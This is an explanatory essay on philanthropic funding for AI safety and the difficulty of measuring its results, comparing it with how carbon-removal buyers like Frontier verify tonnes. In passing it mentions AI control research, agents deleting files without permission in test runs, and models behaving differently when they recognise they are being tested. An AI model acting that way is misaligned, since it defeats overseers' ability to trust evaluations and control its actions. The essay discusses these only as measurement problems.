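# Philanthropic funding for AI safety and the problem of measuring its results

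## Who pays for AI safety work, and what does the money buy?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts against its developers' intentions. AI companies and government institutes do some of this work. Nonprofits, universities and think tanks do much of the rest, often with money from private donors. Those donors' giving has grown fast. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024.

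Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the AI safety field to two organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of human-level AI, but in 2005 the institute turned to countering the danger such a system might pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005; it closed in 2024. A few private donors paid for the early work. One of them, Peter Thiel, became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders.

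From the early 2010s, the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations by evidence and calculation, increasingly shaped the field's culture. That approach is rather awkward to apply here because, as Campos and Schiff point out, some of the harms that worry these donors may appear only in the future, so the donors get little feedback on which strategies work.

### Four kinds of work

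Technical safety research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to limit the damage when they do not. The biggest grant for this work went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or making a system's aims match those of the people it serves. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the grant at $160 million, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. It is known for work on AI control, safety procedures that hold even if the model actively tries to defeat them.

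A model evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One example is Cybench, a test of hacking ability that Percy Liang's group at Stanford University built with Coefficient Giving's support. Grant assessment is the separate activity of judging whether a grant is worth making or whether it achieved anything.

Governance and policy work produces proposals, data and advice for policymakers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites as an example the funder's support for the think tank RAND, which has studied how to enforce limits on AI through the chips it runs on and how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Donors are less interchangeable in this area than in others, because a conservative policy group gains credibility from identifiably conservative donors, and a European group from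 European ones.

Field-building means training people and founding organisations so that more work can be done later. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. More typical recipients are training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses.

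These categories overlap. Epoch AI, which has a new grant of $68 million over three years, publishes data on AI progress, tests models and supplies figures that governments cite.

### Following one grant to its result

Funders divide a grant's results into *output*, *outcome* and *impact*. The output is what the grantee produced, such as Cybench, a test made up of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. An AI model solves them by finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. An outcome is what other people do differently because of the output. In this case, developers and government institutes run Cybench on new models before release, and Coefficient Giving describes it as "a key fixture" of such testing. The impact is the resulting change in what ultimately matters, which for Cybench would be fewer or less damaging cyberattacks than would otherwise have occurred.

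A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which a grant should lead to its intended result. For Cybench it might run as follows:

1. Researchers build a credible test of hacking ability.
2. Developers run it on a model before release.
3. A high score warns them that the model could help attackers.
4. They add safeguards, delay the release or alert the people who defend networks.
5. Attackers get less help than they would have had, and do less damage.

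Anyone can check the first two steps, because the exercises exist and developers publish results from them. There is much less evidence for the later steps. A developer may run the test, record a high score and still release the model on the planned date. If a developer does add safeguards, Cybench is only one of several tests that could have prompted the decision.

The size of the grant's effect also depends on the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. AI companies had their own reasons to find out whether their models could hack, and another university group might have produced a similar set of exercises a few months later. If so, the money bought an earlier or somewhat better test, not the whole practice of testing models before release.

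So funders fall back on a *proxy*, something they can observe in place of the result they care about. The number of developers who run Cybench is a proxy for attacks prevented. A funder can also use a proxy for its work as a whole. Coefficient Giving says that moving money is not its goal, but it treats the total it moves each year as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In an appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the last dollars Good Ventures would spend there. That comparison requires measuring the effects of both in the same unit, and Coefficient Giving didn't name one. It gave sensible reasons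 why outside money might go further, such as the value of independent donors to policy groups, but those reasons don't establish a factor of two to five.

### The sums in late 2026

Published figures for philanthropic giving to AI safety mix pledges, commitments and payments. A *pledge* is a promise to give in the future, often without a date. A *commitment* is normally a grant that a funder has approved for a particular recipient, though the money may be paid over several years. A *payment* is money that has reached the recipient's account. Many of the largest figures also cover medicine, poverty or jobs as well as AI safety.

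Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude its work against biological threats, to which it has committed more than $150 million so far in 2026. The description of the AI total does not mention governance and policy, so the total including that work may be higher.

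Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. This figure is easy to confuse with those above, but it covers every cause the organization supports, including global health and farm animal welfare. AI safety made up about a third of it. More than $200 million of the total came from donors other than Good Ventures.

The other specialised funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million in 2025 and announced $20 to $40 million for 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, reported directing more than $60 million in 2025, and its published running total rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026. Adding these figures together would overstate the field's income, because some funders give through one another and the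 same dollar can be counted twice.

Much larger sums are tied to the AI companies, but very little of that money has reached anyone working on safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with about 26% of the company, a stake then worth some $130 billion. The foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience". This was a pledge in the stricter sense used above, since most of the money had no recipient. By the summer of 2026 the foundation had announced about $130 million in grants and a plan to give $1 billion during the year, both across all its causes. It now lists three programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. AI resilience is the closest to safety work, though it is broader.

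Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has three streams of promised money. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. About half its employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches their pledges. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the third stream in October 2026. This is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares and up to 2% more, at the board's discretion, each time the company's value rises by half. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the company's filing for its stock-market listing, puts the fund at 846,840,960 shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the November 2026 offer price of $83.

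Anthropic says the three streams total roughly 20% of its shares, or about $280 billion at the same price. None of that is reserved for AI safety. The founders and employees can choose their own causes. Anthropic holds the fund through a wholly owned company and has suggested using it for large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI. It has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving, which excludes part of the policy work described above. Some money has moved. The matching programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, according to the filing that Token Runner quotes, but that figure is a company expense and does not show how much went to which causes.

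| Source of money | Sum | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments, often over several years | AI safety, security, field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Largely other donors' gifts, made on its advice | AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million in 2025 | Grants | Mostly AI risk |
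| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Pledge; about $130 million in grants by summer 2026 | Health, AI resilience and other causes |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion at the offer price | Shares in a company that Anthropic owns | Open |
| Anthropic founders and staff | About $210 billion at the offer price | Pledges and company match | The donors' choice |

Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change was $9 to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. That ratio implies an AI safety total of $450 to $750 million, several times Coefficient Giving's own $168 million for 2024, so it depends a good deal on what one counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving was also making the case that the field needed more donors. The ratio is now out of date, because if Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding alone reaches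 $1 billion in 2026, climate philanthropy will be at most 15 times as large, unless it has grown too.

### How much more may come

In a May 2026 essay, Nan Ransohoff, who launched the carbon-removal fund Frontier, estimated that the new AI fortunes could add $37 to $100 billion a year to philanthropic giving across all causes. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025 (Fore, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*), and the country's ultra-wealthy gave $107 billion (Randall 2026, *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*). The top of Ransohoff's range would nearly double giving by the ultra-wealthy. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* equates the coming money to the budgets of 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress, and expresses doubt that anyone can yet absorb it.

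An estimate of this kind multiplies donors' wealth by the share they give away each year. Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, disputes the share used. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes him as saying that the ultra-wealthy have given about 1.2% of their assets a year, many times less than the rate required for the forecast. At 1.2%, donors would need about $3.1 trillion in wealth to give $37 billion a year, and about $8.3 trillion to give $100 billion.

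The known holdings, Anthropic's 20% and the OpenAI Foundation's stake, are worth about $410 billion at the valuations given above. The owners would have to give away 9% of that each year to provide $37 billion, or 24% to provide $100 billion. Ordinary US private foundations must pay out roughly 5% a year. The required rates would be lower if other AI fortunes also contributed, and higher if share prices fell.

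Allardice's figure is an average over many people who have promised nothing, whereas Anthropic's founders have promised four fifths of their shares, which is some reason to expect more from them. But their pledge, as Anthropic describes it, sets an amount and no date, and pledges have a poor reputation among people who work in philanthropy. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, cites the record of the Giving Pledge, the public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth, as a reason not to rely on Ransohoff's numbers. SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy* likewise starts from the observation that many of the very rich give far less than they say they hope to. Coefficient Giving, which is expanding partly to prepare for this money, calls its size and timing unclear. The lower end of the range looks possible within some years if donors keep their pledges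 and give quickly, but the upper end would require a pace of giving with little precedent.

Even the low estimate, Allardice's 1.2%, would be large for AI safety. The same $410 billion would then yield about $5 billion a year for all causes, and a fifth of that would equal everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

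## How are results measured in carbon removal?

Before Ransohoff forecast the wave of AI philanthropy, she worked in carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere and storing it. Buyers in this field can count what their money has bought. At the payments firm Stripe, she launched Frontier, a fund through which a group of companies buy carbon removal together. Anthropic is now one of the buyers.

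Buyers of carbon removal measure results in tonnes of carbon dioxide removed. A tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is removed, so a buyer can compare the price of removing it with a machine in Iceland or a field in Brazil. Frontier lists further conditions in *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal*. The carbon must stay stored for more than 1,000 years, which rules out planting trees, since trees burn and rot. The method must also have a plausible route to costing less than $100 a tonne and to removing more than half a billion tonnes a year. Buyers pay most of the money only after an independent body has verified the tonnes. Donors to AI safety can't compare Cybench with a training course in this way.

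### From a budget to a verified tonne

Frontier calls itself an *advance market commitment*, which is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a set specification. Carbon removal needs a promise like this because everyone benefits from a tonne removed, whoever pays for it, so few people want to pay. In a podcast interview, Pushkin's *A Billion-Dollar Bet on Carbon Removal* (2025), Ransohoff said these commitments suit problems where inventors hold back for lack of future customers and where the buyer can define the product in advance. She would offer a prize instead if companies would expand production on their own once the product had been invented.

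First, each company decides how much to spend on removal every year, and Frontier adds up the sums. Frontier launched in 2022 with $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026 it announced *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, which took the total to $1.8 billion, with purchases running to 2040. Ransohoff described a company's initial sum as an intention to spend, which becomes legally binding only when the company signs a contract with a supplier, so much of the $1.8 billion is still a pledge by the definitions in the previous section.

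Frontier then screens suppliers with help from over 60 outside specialists. It has examined more than 500 companies since 2022. Besides storage, cost and scale, it considers whether the team can deliver, whether the purchase would improve Frontier's mix of methods, and whether buying now would speed up the supplier and the wider field. Those questions have no numerical answer, and *Apply*, the guide for suppliers, says Frontier decides by "both data and judgment".

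The contracts take two forms. In a *prepurchase*, a form of push funding, the buyers pay a young company $250,000 to $1.5 million up front, based on laboratory results. In an *offtake agreement*, a form of pull funding, they promise a price per tonne and pay on delivery. Offtakes are usually worth $10 million to $50 million and account for most of the spending. A supplier can move from a prepurchase to an offtake. NULIFE, a Canadian company that turns biological waste into oil and stores it in salt caverns, got a prepurchase in 2024. It had delivered more than half of that order when Frontier (2025) announced a $44.2 million offtake for 122,000 tonnes, or about $362 per tonne.

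The terms of an offtake are public. Bebbington (2024), in *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template*, explains that the price and volume are fixed so that the supplier can use the contract to borrow from a bank. Before deliveries begin, the supplier must meet conditions such as getting a site permit and an approved protocol, the written rules for measuring the tonnes. A supplier that falls below a minimum quantity can lose the contract but normally pays no damages, because many projects will fail and Frontier doesn't want to scare entrepreneurs away from the field.

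A tonne counts as delivered only when a *credit issuer* has confirmed that it meets the protocol and entered it on a public register. Frontier had reviewed seven issuers by March 2026 and approved four. Its criteria, in *Approved credit issuers & protocols for offtakes*, are largely about incentives. For instance, an issuer should not earn fees that rise with the number of credits it issues, and it needs controls on conflicts of interest between suppliers and the people who check their work. Prepurchases do not go through an outside issuer, and the buyers decide whether to accept those tonnes with advice from a scientific review.

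### What the buyers have so far

By October 2026, according to Frontier's *Progress* page, the buyers had contracted for 1,835,427 tonnes for $679 million, an average of about $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5%. At the average price, the delivered tonnes would be worth about $34 million, or 2% of the $1.8 billion headline figure.

The table shows the average contract price for each method, calculated from the totals in Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives*, and Frontier's June 2026 estimate of what the method could cost at very large scale.

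| Method | Tonnes contracted | Average price per tonne | Estimated cost at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing plant matter and organic waste | 1.1 million | about $340 | $60–200 |
| Spreading crushed rock on farmland | 333,000 | about $360 | $75–200 |
| Ocean methods | 249,000 | about $400 | $70–200 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from air by machine | 141,000 | about $720 | $200–300 |
| Letting crushed rock absorb carbon dioxide in piles | 7,800 (all mineral methods) | about $830 | $80–120 |

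The last column gives forecasts, some of which have already changed. In August 2025 Frontier (2025) forecast that adding alkaline minerals to the ocean would cost about $50 to $160 a tonne. By June 2026 the range was $70 to $200. Frontier (2026) told its buyers in January that it was increasingly confident of a path to less than $80 for the rock piles, but by June the range started at $80. Even the lowest forecast for capture by machine is above the $100 target, though Frontier's buyers have put about $100 million into the method.

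Contracted totals can also fall. In December 2025, ESG Dive reported higher totals of over $713 million and 1,886,898 tonnes. The buyers have signed new contracts since then, so the drop probably means that some older ones shrank or ended, as the terms allow. Slow delivery is normal across the industry. *Reflecting on Progress*, a review that uses data from the tracking service CDR.fyi, puts deliveries in 2025 at 2.7% of the volume purchased.

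A simple example shows how much the form of contract matters. A company prepays $1 million at $500 a tonne, so it has ordered 2,000 tonnes. The supplier delivers 70% of them, or 1,400. Reviewers deduct 10% of those because the measurements are uncertain, which leaves 1,260 tonnes at about $794 each. Under an offtake the company would have paid $500 for each of the 1,260, or $630,000 in all, and kept the other $370,000. Either way it ends up with a number that it can compare with the number it expected. (In practice Frontier expects offtake suppliers to discount their volume for measurement uncertainty before they sign.)

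### How certain is a verified tonne?

The method of measurement depends on where the carbon goes. A facility that captures carbon dioxide and pumps it underground can measure the amount with a meter on the pipe. Ransohoff makes a similar point about rock piles, where the carbon stays in place and an inspector can examine it.

In enhanced rock weathering, suppliers spread crushed rock on farmland. Rain slowly dissolves the rock, and the reaction turns carbon dioxide into bicarbonate, which rivers carry to the sea. The carbon can't be metered in a pipe, so the supplier samples the soil to work out how much rock has dissolved. The chemical changes can be small compared with the natural variation within a field, and some of the carbon may escape again on its way to the ocean. Buyers also have to wait for results. In a January letter to its buyers, Frontier (2025) reported that the supplier Lithos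 had spread 300,000 tonnes of rock, enough to remove 75,000 tonnes, but that the removal would be delivered only as the rock weathered and staff sampled the fields. Frontier believes suppliers will have to replace direct soil measurements with models "without sacrificing rigor" to work at a scale of a billion tonnes a year, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

Measuring ocean alkalinity enhancement already relies on models. A supplier adds alkaline minerals to seawater, which then absorbs more carbon dioxide from the air. Much of the absorption happens later, after currents have spread the treated water too thinly for instruments to detect the effect. The supplier can measure what it added, but must estimate much of the rest with a computer model of the ocean. Planetary, a company that works from coastal outfalls, delivered the first verified tonnes of this kind of removal in 2025, and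 Frontier's buyers then agreed to pay it $31.3 million for more. Frontier (2026) maintains that suppliers can now measure such removal confidently at well-studied sites, using protocols that allow for uncertainty. This claim does not extend to other sites, and Frontier has committed money to the method.

The rules may also change during a contract. Bebbington's template lets the parties update the protocol as the science improves, but does not provide for a new price or quantity when they do. So two tonnes verified a few years apart at the same project might not represent quite the same amount of carbon.

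These weaknesses are real but limited. If only 70% of the tonnes credited to rock weathering were genuine, an apparent price of $362 per tonne would really be $517. The buyer would have overpaid badly but would still know roughly what a tonne costs.

### Avoided emissions are another matter

Carbon offsets have a much worse record. An offset is a credit that a company buys to count against its own emissions. Most offsets sold to date represent *avoided emissions*, not removal. A seller protects a forest or hands out efficient stoves, then sells credits for the carbon dioxide that would otherwise have entered the air. People often confuse avoided emissions with removal. Climate Now's *Episode 134*, for example, introduces the voluntary offset market as a way to sponsor carbon removal projects. Frontier does not buy avoided emissions.

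Avoided tonnes are hard to measure because each is the difference between what happened and a forecast of what would have happened without the project. Suppose a project's developer predicts that loggers will clear 1,000 hectares of forest, and they clear 200. The developer sells credits for 800 hectares. If the loggers would have cleared only 250 without the project, it saved 50 hectares, and the other 750 were never going to be cleared, even though every measurement of the forest was accurate.

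Researchers have found errors of about that size. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (Thales West and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 forest-protection sites in six countries with similar places that had no project. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than claimed. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Benedict Probst and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of several kinds of project and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. At that rate, buying credits at $10 each costs more than $60 per tonne actually reduced.

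The results varied by type of project. Probst and colleagues found no significant reductions from wind farms in China, which developers might well have built anyway. For projects that destroy HFC-23, a waste gas from chemical plants, 68% of the credits represented real emission reductions. A factory can meter the gas it destroys, and without a payment or a law it has little reason to destroy any.

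Measuring carbon removal also requires estimating what would have happened without the funding. If a company buries farm waste, some of the carbon might have stayed in the soil anyway, and Frontier requires suppliers to show that their tonnes are additional. But the problem is usually smaller here, because hardly anyone would run a carbon-capture machine if nobody paid for the removal.

### Is Frontier making removal cheaper?

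Frontier aims to help create an industry that can cheaply remove the 5 to 10 billion tonnes a year it estimates the world will need to remove by 2050. It therefore deliberately buys expensive tonnes from new companies, and it was never meant to be judged on 1.8 million tonnes. Ranking it by cost per delivered tonne would push it towards mature, cheaper methods and away from that aim.

Frontier has to use proxies to measure progress toward its larger aim, much as an AI safety funder does. In its January 2025 letter, it said it was "too early to say definitively" whether its work was helping, but offered some early signs. Its buyers had been the first customer for 78% of the companies that received prepurchases. Its portfolio companies had raised more than $400 million from investors during 2024. In an anonymous survey sent to its 44 companies, 97% of founders said that Frontier had accelerated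 their progress, and 83% said it had done so significantly. Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* adds another sign, the number of companies that apply.

None of this is strong evidence. A company's first customer isn't necessarily indispensable to it, and investors may like the same companies as Frontier for the same reasons. The founders were rating a customer they might hope would order again. Some of them evidently didn't reply, since no whole number out of 44 comes to 83%. The survey also left out the companies that Frontier turned down, whose progress would have made a useful comparison.

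Microsoft is a much larger buyer than Frontier. By June 2026 it had bought about 37 million credits, roughly 75% of all engineered removal, according to a Taiwanese news agency report, CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026). That is about 20 times what Frontier's buyers have contracted for. Microsoft has since told some suppliers that it is pausing purchases. If removal becomes cheap, Microsoft and several governments will also have grounds to claim they helped. If suppliers go bankrupt because Microsoft has stopped buying, their failure will be weak evidence about whether Frontier chose well. Ransohoff expects to need about a decade to know whether Frontier had the effect she wanted.

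A decade may not settle it either, judging by the vaccine programme that Frontier copied. Donors committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccine for low-income countries (Kremer, Levin and Snyder 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*). Frontier credits the programme with accelerating the vaccine's development and saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF 2020) agrees that it increased supply but denies that it accelerated research, because a vaccine against the disease already existed. Health workers can count doses, but the count doesn't show what drug companies would have done without the money, which is what the two sides disagree about.

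### The part that depends on governments

Frontier's plan also needs new laws. Ransohoff roughly estimates that removing 10 billion tonnes a year at $100 each would cost $1 trillion a year, which no group of companies will pay. Frontier now favours projects with a credible account of how public policy will cover the cost once its own contracts end. Other donors fund charities that campaign for such policy, including subsidies, regulations and research budgets, but these donors have no direct way to measure their results.

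The result of a policy campaign can still be expressed in tonnes. Imagine a $1 million campaign for a subsidy that would remove 10 million tonnes if it became law. If the campaign raises the chance of passage by two percentage points, the expected result is 200,000 tonnes at $5 each, far less than Frontier pays per tonne for anything it buys. If it raises the chance by a tenth of a point, the expected result is 10,000 tonnes at $100 each. The estimate depends on a change in probability that nobody can observe, before or after the vote.

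Organisations that recommend climate charities know this and mostly compare options instead of estimating the impact of each. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, assumes that every climate strategy is highly uncertain. In *A guide to the changing landscape of high impact climate philanthropy*, it looks for "confidence in impact differentials", meaning good reasons to think one option is better than another even without reliable figures for either. It considers together the unknowns that affect many strategies at once, such as whether existing technologies will be enough, and favours a diversified portfolio. Giving Green, another adviser, ranks strategies by their scale, feasibility and need for funding. These are sensible ways to choose a charity, but they do little to help a donor find out later whether the choice was right.

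A climate donor can pay for carbon removal that is metered, removal that is estimated with a model, or a slightly better chance of a law passing, and the evidence gets weaker in that order. Frontier's budget covers much of this range. In September 2026 it gave $2.1 million to two universities and two other groups for research on ocean alkalinity, and those grants will produce findings rather than remove carbon. Judging whether that money was well spent will be much like judging a grant to a university group that studies AI models. A campaign for a removal subsidy is likewise hard to assess for many of the same reasons as a campaign for an AI law. How measurable a result is depends more on the kind of work than on the cause. Even in policy work, though, climate donors have the advantage of being able to debate the result in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

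## Why is there no comparable measure for AI safety?

Six obstacles keep AI safety donors from having a measure comparable to the verified tonne. Climate donors face some of these obstacles too, but AI safety donors face all six. The obstacles affect research, model evaluations and governance to different degrees.

### Donors disagree about which harms matter

Tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, but AI could do many kinds of damage. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Coefficient Giving worries most about extreme misuse such as the design of biological weapons, about people losing control of AI agents, and about changes so fast that they set off a security crisis. They often find regulation aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. A donor who worries mainly about fraud or discrimination would want different results for the same money.

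Even donors who agreed on a list of harms would have trouble adding them up, because there is no natural common unit for stolen money, deaths and lost democracies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a mid-2026 survey that asked experts to compare slow AI progress with progress so rapid that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of eight large democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

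Expected deaths prevented could serve as a unit for part of the field. Suppose a grant removes one thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. If the risk is 10%, the grant prevents 80,000 expected deaths, and if it is 2%, the grant prevents 16,000. But estimates of the risk vary by far more than a factor of five. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero, which would mean the grant prevents almost no expected deaths.

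Surveys don't give a settled number either. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper also surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before the discussion began. Their mean answer to a nearly identical question was 50.5%, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that some use "doom" to mean extinction while others include permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone.

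More discussion may not help much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists debated the risks with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. Neither side materially changed the other's views, despite having four months and incentives to share their best arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that the experts who know least about AI safety are also the least worried. Reading more about it might make them more worried, or people who are already worried might be more likely to read about it.

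Part of the disagreement is about values. In 2020 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said it chose to fund AI work partly because of *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. A longtermist counts extinction as the loss of all future generations as well as the deaths of everyone alive, and no discovery about AI could show whether that view is right.

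This problem is worst for governance, because a single law can reduce one harm and increase another. A research team or testing group can at least choose a unit for its own project, such as the share of attacks a safeguard blocks, but a funder can't add that percentage to another project's score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

### Success means that nothing happens

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that a programme of grants cuts it to 0.9%. This would be a superb result for a donor. To detect it with a trial, a researcher would need two groups of worlds, one with the grants and one without. By the usual standards, the trial should have no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The standard formula gives the number of years of observation required in each group:

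n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0.991) ÷ (0.01 − 0.009)² ≈ 148,000

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The next bracket measures how much the count of catastrophes would vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to detect. In 148,000 years, the group without grants would suffer about 1,480 catastrophes and the group with them about 1,332. In a smaller sample, chance could easily produce a gap of that proportion. Researchers have only one world to study, which gives them one observation a year and no control group.

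The 1% starting figure is higher than many experts would accept. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert forecasts a 10% risk by 2100, or about 0.14% a year if spread evenly. Detecting a one-tenth cut in that risk would take more than a million years in each group.

A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence that the grants worked. A donor who began with even odds on whether the risk was 1% or 0.9% a year would, after that decade, put the probability of the lower figure at 50.25%. Even if the grants had removed the risk completely, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a risk of 1% a year at the 5% level. A catastrophe next year wouldn't prove that the grants had failed, either, because one could still happen if they had cut the risk to 0.9%.

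Counting smaller disasters instead would also take too long. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, or about 4% a year. At that rate, a trial would need more than 1,100 years in each group to detect an intervention that halved the risk. Small disasters might also be a misleading proxy for large ones. Some forecasters in the survey expected early disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules. If so, a world with more small accidents might have a lower risk of a large one.

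Model evaluations avoid much of this problem because developers can collect a large enough sample. If an AI agent deletes files without permission in 1% of its test runs, its developer can run the old version and a new one 148,000 times each and detect a fall to 0.9%. The result applies only to the test, however, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers who test a safeguard on existing models can also collect large samples. The problem is worst in governance, because there are few governments to compare and each usually passes a given law only once.

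### Many people can claim the same result

Several AI developers have adopted "if-then" policies, under which they will add specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Berger and Oehlsen name six organisations that helped to develop the idea: three AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), a British government department, the model-testing group METR, and a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

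If all six donors were essential, each could truthfully claim that the policies would not exist without it, and if each took credit for the whole result, together they would claim six times what happened. If instead any five would have been enough, removing any one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though together they produced the policies. Both calculations apply the definition of a counterfactual correctly, but the effects of separate contributors need not add up to the effect of the group.

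The same difficulty arises outside AI, even with a well-documented success. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 essay by its programme director Luke Muehlhauser, opens with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left more than 27,000 nuclear weapons in a disintegrating country. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a report on the danger by Ash Carter and others. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced a bill to pay for dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

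Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on senators, which is unusually good testimony for a grant. But according to a later account by Carter and William Perry, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft the law with three of the staff. The foundations may have caused the law, improved it, or brought it forward by some months. Congress supplied the hundreds of millions of dollars, and engineers dismantled the warheads.

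Governance work nearly always involves many people, which makes credit harder to trace than in research, where papers have named authors and later researchers can report which method they used. It is also fairly easy to find out who built a model evaluation, but not who persuaded a developer to act on a bad score.

### The result may come too late

In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of *transformative AI* by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The final result of a 2016 grant to prepare for such systems might not be visible for 20 years, but the funder still had to choose new grants every year.

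Carbon buyers also wait for their main result, but they receive tonnes of carbon removal along the way. An AI safety funder needs early signs that predict the later result, and one test of such signs was discouraging. The tournament that Karger and colleagues describe began in 2022, and its 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a funder can't use the short-term record to decide whether the worried or the unworried participants are right about 2100.

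The next group of questions resolves in 2030. If Coefficient Giving keeps committing money at the pace it expects for 2026, it will commit another $3 billion before 2030.

Slow feedback may also make judgement worse. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the risk of an embarrassing error was further away. Grantmakers work under similar conditions, and there is little reason to think they avoid this bias.

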